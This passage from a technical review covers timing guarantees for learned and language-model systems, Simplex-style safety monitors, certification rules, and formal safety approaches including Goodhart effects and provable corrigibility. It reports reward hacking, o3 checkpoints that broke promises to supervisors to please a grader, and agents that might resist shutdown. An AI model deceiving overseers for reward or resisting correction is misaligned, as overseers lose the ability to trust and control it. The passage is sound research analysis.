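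Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large neural networks, are harder to analyse because they divide work among thousands of small units and manufacturers disclose little about how the hardware schedules that work. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) argues that stable outputs and reliable timing are separate properties on a shared chip, and proposes measuring both before a medical device goes on sale.

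### Guarantees for systems with unproved parts

Engineers don't have to prove everything about every component. With *imprecise computation*, a method from the late 1980s, each task has a mandatory part and an optional part. Suppose a robot has to choose a movement every 100 ms. The mandatory part finds a safe movement in at most 20 ms, and the optional part uses any spare time to look for a better one. The schedulability test covers only the mandatory part. The optional part can be an anytime algorithm of unknown quality, as long as the system can stop it on time and check that its result is safe.

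*Mixed-criticality scheduling*, which Steve Vestal introduced in 2007, deals with WCET limits that are much higher than typical running times. Suppose a braking task runs every 20 ms. Its longest measured time is 6 ms, but its proved limit is 11 ms. A display task needs 3 ms every 5 ms. If the braking task is budgeted at its proved limit, the two tasks need 115% of the processor, so no schedule can guarantee both.

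The designer can guarantee both tasks only while braking takes at most 6 ms. The display has the shorter period and runs first, so it runs three times in the first 15 ms and leaves 6 ms for braking. If braking hasn't finished by then, the system suspends the display and braking uses the last 5 ms. Braking therefore always meets its deadline, but the guarantee for the display holds only if the measurements are right.

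The *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, goes further by allowing an unverified program to control the machine. It adds a simple, verified backup controller and a monitor that switches control between them. The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent an accident.

For example, suppose a learned controller drives a car at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. The monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, the car can accelerate by at most 3 m/s², and the backup brakes at 5 m/s². By the next check, the car could travel 2.0 metres and reach 20.3 metres per second. The backup would then need 20.3²/10 = 41.2 metres to stop. The monitor should therefore leave the learned controller in charge only if at least 43.3 metres are clear.

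This guarantee depends on both a time limit and a model of the car. If the monitor ran only every half second, the car would need about 57 metres to stop. On a slippery road where the brakes can slow it at only 2 m/s², it would need about 105 metres even with the faster checks. The sensors also have to detect the obstacle. But the proof's only assumptions about the learned controller are that it can't exceed the car's physical limits or interfere with the monitor and brakes. A developer can therefore replace the controller or give it more computing power without repeating the proof, whereas a proof about the controller itself would have to be redone.

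A cautious backup may take over too often, and a better one may be hard to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, published in 2022, describes a design that checks the backup's plans while the system runs, so the backup doesn't have to be verified in advance. These checks also take time, so they need their own WCET limit.

### Neural networks

A fixed neural network performs nearly the same number of operations for every input. Each layer multiplies arrays of known size, so the loop bounds are constants. This makes networks easier to analyse than much ordinary software.

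The number of operations alone is a poor guide to running time. Lee, Choi and Park (2026), in *Hidden Costs for Inference with Deep Network on Embedded System Devices*, compared ten image classifiers on a small device. They found that counting multiplications and additions leaves out the time the device spends on other operations between arrays. *Robust DNN Partitioning and Resource Allocation Under Uncertain Inference Time* (2025) reviews evidence that running times vary with the data, the supporting software and the hardware.

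Special hardware can remove much of this variation. *MultiVic* (2025) describes a processor whose cores keep their data in private memories. A schedule fixed in advance determines when data arrives and when each calculation starts. Engineers can then add up the limits for the parts to get a WCET for the whole network, though they must still assume the slowest response from main memory.

### Language models and agents

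A language model runs its network once for each token, and nobody knows in advance how many tokens an answer will need. Fan, Zou and Ma (2025), in *TimeBill*, predicted the time for reading a prompt with an average error of 1.2%, and the time for each token with an average error of 1.7%. The length of the answer was much harder to predict, and their best predictor was off by an average of 43 tokens on a test set.

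Fan and colleagues' system estimates a worst-case time by multiplying the answer's predicted length by five, up to a maximum length. If the estimate exceeds the time allowed, the system discards part of the model's stored information about the prompt so that each token takes less time. With five seconds per answer, raising the multiplier to five improved both the share of answers finished on time and their average quality. Higher multipliers lowered quality because the system discarded too much. They call the estimate a worst-case execution time (WCET), but it isn't a proved limit because it comes from a fitted formula and a guess about length.

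*Agentic Driving Coach* (2026) also sets deadlines by measurement. It ran each of three Llama 3 models 300 times on a workstation and used each model's longest time as its deadline, which was 186 ms for the smallest model and 613 ms for the largest. Even if conditions never change, the next run has about a 1 in 301 chance of taking longer than all 300. At one call a second, that is about once every five minutes, so the system needs a way to handle late answers.

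A developer can set a firm limit on an agent's running time by limiting its tokens, tool calls and steps. Suppose the agent takes at most 1 second to read a prompt and 20 ms to write each token, and may write 500 tokens per step, so that each step takes at most 11 seconds. If each step also includes one call to an outside tool, which the system abandons after 5 seconds, eight steps take at most 128 seconds. The agent may not have an answer by then, so the system also needs a default action.

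The limit of 20 ms per token is hard to guarantee on a shared server. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) tested a single GPU running Qwen3-8B. When 56 requests arrived at once instead of 8, total output tripled, but the share of reasoning answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%. Better scheduling can help only up to a point. *Flow-Controlled Scheduling for LLM Inference with Provable Stability Guarantees* (2026) proves that if the expected work exceeds the memory available for the requests' stored context, waiting times grow without limit under any schedule. This limit resembles the rule that ordinary tasks can't use more than 100% of a processor.

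A default action guarantees that the system acts on time, but it may discard the most useful answers. Barazandeh and colleagues tested this with 1,200 simulated decisions about whether to accept or reject a laboratory sample. If Claude Haiku 5.5 didn't answer within 2.1 seconds, the system rejected the sample. When the model reasoned before answering, its late answers would have been worth about 0.25 more than rejection on average, on a scale where accepting a good sample is worth about 1. Its on-time answers were worth only 0.05 more. The model seems to have taken longest on the decisions where its reasoning mattered most, so multiplying the share of answers that arrived on time by the average quality of all answers would overstate the benefit of reasoning.

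Another option is to keep the language model out of urgent decisions. In *When Do LLM Agents Help?* (2026), agents set the rules for a scheduler that assigns computing tasks from autonomous vehicles. A fixed program then assigns each task according to those rules, so the time it takes to assign a task doesn't depend on the language model. This protects only the timing, since a bad rule could still lead to bad assignments.

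### Certification rules

Aviation authorities assess software mainly by whether it meets its written requirements. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires more evidence for software whose failure would be more serious. A developer has to justify the program's timing where it matters, but doesn't have to show that no better program exists.

Learned software fits this system poorly, because nobody can write down what a network should do for every image or sentence. EASA (2026) acknowledges this difficulty in a conference paper. Its approach is to ask for evidence about the training data, the conditions in which the system will operate, its robustness, and monitoring after deployment. The agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and issued draft guidance in June 2026 that covers reinforcement learning and operations with no human present.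 It also recommends extra safeguards for multicore chips, such as an independent "safety net" that works whatever the cause of a fault, much like a Simplex monitor.

Car makers use ISO 26262, which deals with hazards from faults in electronic systems. It requires them to prevent less critical software from delaying or otherwise disrupting more critical software. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without any fault, such as when a camera system finishes every calculation on time but doesn't recognise a pedestrian.

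## What must be added before an optimality theorem says anything about safety?

A bounded-optimal program can still be dangerous. To get from "this program is bounded-optimal" to "this system is safe", a designer needs five more premises:

- The utility function says what the designer wants.
- The assumed distribution over environments covers the situations the system will meet.
- The model of the machine matches the hardware.
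- The program on the machine is the one in the theorem.
- The best attainable score is high enough to rule out unacceptable risks.

The theorem supports none of these five premises. A designer who is 95% sure of each one can only conclude that the probability of all five holding is at least 75%. The last premise can fail even if the others hold, because the program that is best on average may still cause rare catastrophes.

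### Environments and hardware

Deployment can change the environment. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) points out that once people are used to self-driving cars, they may drive more aggressively around them, so a million safe miles may not predict the safety of the next million. The definition of bounded optimality allows environments that react to the agent, but the designer has to include the reaction in the model of the environment.

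Small modelling errors also add up. Suppose a system provably stays safe for n steps in a model of its environment, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the real system then stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 864,000 steps a day. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for a day is only 42%, though the true probability may be higher because not every modelling error causes harm.

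An accurate model isn't enough to guarantee safety either. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) surveys how errors in observation, memory, planning and execution can lead to unsafe decisions even when a model predicts well.

The hardware premise is easier to test, but it has limits too. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes a critic's example, the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers verified that its software would run as designed, but they did not prove that the landing would succeed or that no short circuit or defective transistor would stop the computer.

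### Optimising the wrong utility

If the utility function is wrong, a program that scores higher on it can be worse for the designer. Suppose a designer scores programs with a test. Of the programs the machine can run, 999 in 1,000 score exactly what they are worth to the designer, which is between 0 and 1. The others exploit a flaw in the test and score 2, but are worth −5.

A designer who tries ten programs at random and keeps the top scorer has a 1% chance of choosing an exploit. With 10,000 programs, the chance is over 99.99%. The program that is bounded-optimal for the test is certain to be an exploit. If the exploits are too slow for the present machine, upgrading it could double the best test score but lower the chosen program's true value to −5.

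Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that this danger is general. They write the measured score as the true value plus a discrepancy. Recent theorems suggest that the effect of selecting ever higher scores depends on whether extreme values are more common in the true value or in the discrepancy. If they are more common in the true value, the top scorers are mostly good. If not, the top scorers mostly owe their position to errors, and more optimisation becomes useless or, in the worst case, harmful. In a well-known example, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled endlessly to collect checkpoint rewards and never finished the race.

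Since nobody can write down the true value exactly, Maier and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell in advance at what point further optimisation becomes harmful. So they call for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI, for instance by stopping training early or restricting the model's capacity.

In the example, a limit helps a great deal. If the honest programs' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a designer who accepts the first program that scores at least 0.9 has only a 1% chance of getting an exploit, but has also given up on bounded optimality.

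The case for a universal limit is weaker. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover specific families of distributions, and not knowing how large the discrepancies get doesn't show that they are large. If the measured score is within η of the true value for *every* program the machine can run, the program with the best measured score is within 2η of the true optimum. The danger therefore comes from large errors on a few programs. A designer may be able to rule these out for the mail sorter's sequences of networks, but is unlikely to do so for every program that fits in eight megabytes, so restricting an optimality proof to a narrow class makes it safer as well as less impressive.

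Dalrymple and colleagues instead propose safety requirements that a system can satisfy completely. For example, a program that must keep a temperature below 50 degrees gains nothing by lowering it further once it is below that limit. This removes the pressure to go to extremes, but it doesn't fix a requirement that leaves something out.

### What does training select?

Developers don't derive language models from a theorem. Training adjusts a model's weights to improve a score on examples, and Maier and colleagues divide the resulting shortfall into three parts:

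total error = optimisation error + estimation error + approximation error

For example, suppose the best possible image classifier gets 2% of new images wrong, and the best network of a given size gets 3% wrong. The network of that size that fits the training images best gets 5% of new images wrong, and the network that training produces gets 6% wrong. The approximation error is one percentage point, the estimation error is two and the optimisation error is one. If the machine can run only networks of that size, the trained network's error rate is three points higher than that of the bounded-optimal network.

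(Maier and colleagues state that none of the three errors can be negative. In fact the optimisation error can be, because a network that stops training early sometimes does better on new images than the one that fits the training images best.)

Even a perfect search would find only the best program for the reward. In reinforcement learning, the reward comes from a *grader*, an automated process that scores the model's outputs. A model that does what its developers intend and a model that does whatever the grader rewards behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. Both can be optimal, like the two driving programs that differ only in snow.

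Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell such models apart. They made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. They then gave both copies a task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, without safety training.

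| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader against users and developers. The models' choices changed comparatively little when the documents put two other authorities in conflict, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to documents. Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. Training it to cheat for reward raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

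These versions had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the models people use. But the experiment undermines the premise about the utility function for trained models in general. A proof that a model earns the highest possible reward would not show what the model does when no grader is present or when the grader is wrong.

### Proving safety without optimality

Dalrymple and colleagues propose proving that a system is safe, whether or not it is optimal. Their approach, *guaranteed-safe AI*, has three components. A *world model* describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. The proof may instead put an upper limit on the probability that the system violates the specification.

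Suppose water flows into a tank at between 2 and 5 litres per second, and a drain can remove 6. The specification is that the tank never overflows. A program that opens the drain whenever the tank is more than half full meets this specification, provided the drain opens before the other half can fill. If that half holds 100 litres, the program has 20 seconds at the fastest inflow. The proof covers every inflow in the range, so the designer doesn't need to know how likely each one is. A proof of optimality would need those probabilities, a value for the stored water and a comparison with every other program.

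The model only has to be right about the limits. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people the same way, as a set of possible behaviours instead of an exact prediction. But if the set is too wide, the proof becomes impossible. For example, if the inflow could reach 10 litres per second for long enough, no program could prevent an overflow.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that this scheme only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible. Ammann replies that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one makes them explicit. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what actually happens and hand control to a verified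 backup if they diverge.

The guarantee still depends on a premise about the environment, but a range is easier to defend than a probability distribution. The definition of guaranteed safety is also lenient, since it accepts a proof that an estimate of the risk will *eventually* become correct with enough computing. Such a proof is little help if nobody can tell when the estimate has become correct.

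Yoshua Bengio's talk *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment* describes a version for learned models. A robot faces two doors, and two theories fit everything it has observed. In one theory, going left kills people and going right leads to cake. In the other, going left leads to cake and going right is harmless. A robot that considers both theories goes right, because neither predicts harm there. The proposed system would use all theories that fit the data to estimate the probability that an action causes harm, and block the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. Calculating this exactly is intractable because the number of theories grows exponentially, so Bengio proposes training neural networks to find the likely ones. He hopes that more computing would make such a system safer.

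*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents, while they act, learn world models that a verifier can analyse.

Engineers already use hand-made models to verify controllers for aircraft and self-driving cars, but nobody has produced such a guarantee for a general-purpose AI system. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on the approach. In November 2025, it said that it had stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning part of its programme and would broaden its work on tools for mathematical proof (ARIA, 2025). Since May 2026, the programme has focused more narrowly on these tools and on cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The new plan, described in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, is to let large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified software and other products.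 Software is a good place to start because the rules of a programming language supply much of the world model.

### Kosoy's division of labour

Kosoy divides the problem into two tasks. The first is to state a mathematical condition and prove that any agent that meets it is safe. The second is to find an efficient learning algorithm that meets the condition. Kosoy expects much of the progress on the second task to come from general learning theory, which already attracts many researchers outside AI safety.

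A common objection is that it may not be possible to do the tasks separately. An algorithm that can discover new concepts may have to plan, experiment and direct its own attention, and it might try to stop people from switching it off. Proving that it meets the safety condition would then require solving most of the safety problem. Kosoy replies that human brains and deep learning show that powerful learning algorithms exist, and that their generality suggests that what they can learn has a simple mathematical description.

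The objection doesn't break the logic, because an algorithm that seizes the off-switch fails any condition that rules this out, however the algorithm works inside. But the existence of brains doesn't show that any efficient algorithm meets a condition strict enough for safety. The condition also covers only effects that the theory models, so it wouldn't cover a program's influence on the world through a hardware fault.

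### Nayebi's bounds on agreement

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies what it costs for people and AI systems to agree on what they want. There are N agents, including people, and M objectives. The agents exchange messages until, for each objective, any two agents' expectations differ by at most ε, with a probability of more than 1 − δ. Nayebi proves that in some cases every method of communication needs at least on the order of

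M · N² · log(1/ε)

bits, even if the agents have unlimited computing power. Ignoring the unknown constant factor, ten objectives, five agents and ε = 0.01 require about 1,700 bits, the length of a short text message. With a separate objective for each of 2⁴⁰ situations, the figure is about 23 terabytes. The bound is therefore a good reason to keep the list of objectives short, but not an obstacle to agreeing on a few.

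In Nayebi's model, agents with limited computing power learn about each other by drawing samples, and they need about 1/ν samples to find a disagreement of size ν. If the disagreement concerns a state whose probability shrinks exponentially with the number of states D, they need about e^D samples, or about 10⁴³ when D is 100. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking is inevitable in large state spaces and recommends concentrating on the situations that matter most for safety. The proof assumes that agents can only sample and evaluate objectives, so it doesn't apply to a verifier that can read a specification or a program's code.

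Agreement also isn't safety. The agents could agree on a bad objective, or agree on a good one and then fail to pursue it.

### Corrigibility with errors

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes a short list of objectives for *corrigibility*, which means that an agent accepts correction and shutdown. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five utilities:

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

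U₁ rewards waiting for human approval, U₂ keeping the off-switch working, U₃ telling the truth, U₄ avoiding irreversible effects and U₅ doing the task. The weights decrease from α₁ to α₅. If task utility lies between −B and B, and c is the smallest penalty for an irreversible effect, three margins must be positive:

Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅

Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅

Δ₃ = cα₄ − 2Bα₅

The agent then never gains by trading safety for success at the task. With B = 1 and c = 0.5, the weights 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 give margins of 1, 5 and 0.5.

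A real agent learns its utilities imperfectly and plans imperfectly. Let ε_model be the largest error in its learned total utility, and ε_ctrl the utility it loses through imperfect planning. In a single round, the probability that it acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or does something irreversible is at most:

(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) · (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

With the weights above and both errors at 0.001, this is 1.6%. But ε_model has to cover every possible history, including ones that never appeared in training, so ordinary test results can't establish it.

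The extension to several rounds is much weaker than it looks, because it covers only agents that care very little about later rounds. The agent multiplies the value of each later round by a discount factor γ, and the theorem requires every margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, after α₅ is multiplied by B. By the definitions above, the smallest margin is always less than a fifth of that sum, so γ must be below 1/11.

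The failure bound is also proportional to 1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γ^(T−1), where T is the number of rounds, so each extra round multiplies the bound by more than eleven. For ten rounds, this factor exceeds 2.5 billion. An agent that treated every round separately would avoid this growth, but a bound of 1.6% per round would still add up to 16% over ten rounds.

Nayebi also states that a computer can check in randomised polynomial time whether an agent has exactly zero probability of violating corrigibility within a limited number of steps. This seems too strong because, as with certifying a worst-case score, checking an agent that misbehaves only if it guesses a solution to a 3-SAT formula would amount to solving 3-SAT.

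Weights like these offer one direct way to get from bounded optimality to safety. Suppose an unapproved action lowers the score by K, everything else contributes between 0 and 1, and the machine can run a simple program that always waits for approval. That program scores at least 0. A program that acts without approval with probability p scores at most 1 − Kp, so a bounded-optimal program must have p ≤ 1/K. With K = 1,000, p is at most 0.1%.

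This argument works on any machine that can run the simple program, even if nobody knows which program is best. It still requires a utility function that detects every unapproved action and a correct distribution over environments. But it doesn't need optimality, because any program that scores at least as well as the simple one has the same property.

### Comparing the targets

| Target | What the designer has to prove | Who bears the computing cost | Results so far |
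|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded optimality | No other program on the machine scores higher | The designer, before deployment | Small classes, such as sequences of 40 networks |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | The system meets a specification in a world model | The verifier, before deployment or before each action | Controllers with hand-made models |
| Kosoy's division | A condition implies safety, and an efficient algorithm meets it | The learning algorithm, as it runs | Algorithms for restricted problems |
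| Nayebi's agreement | People and AI systems agree on every objective | Everyone who exchanges messages | Theorems and algorithms, some with impractical running times |
| Nayebi's corrigible agent | Learning and planning errors are smaller than the safety margins | The developer in training, and the agent as it runs | Theorems and a proposed design for language models |

Guaranteed-safe AI has a practical advantage over bounded optimality when developers replace their systems often. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that developers can reuse the same world model and specification for many AI systems. They then have to repeat only the verification, whereas a new machine changes the set of programs that an optimality proof must compare the agent with.
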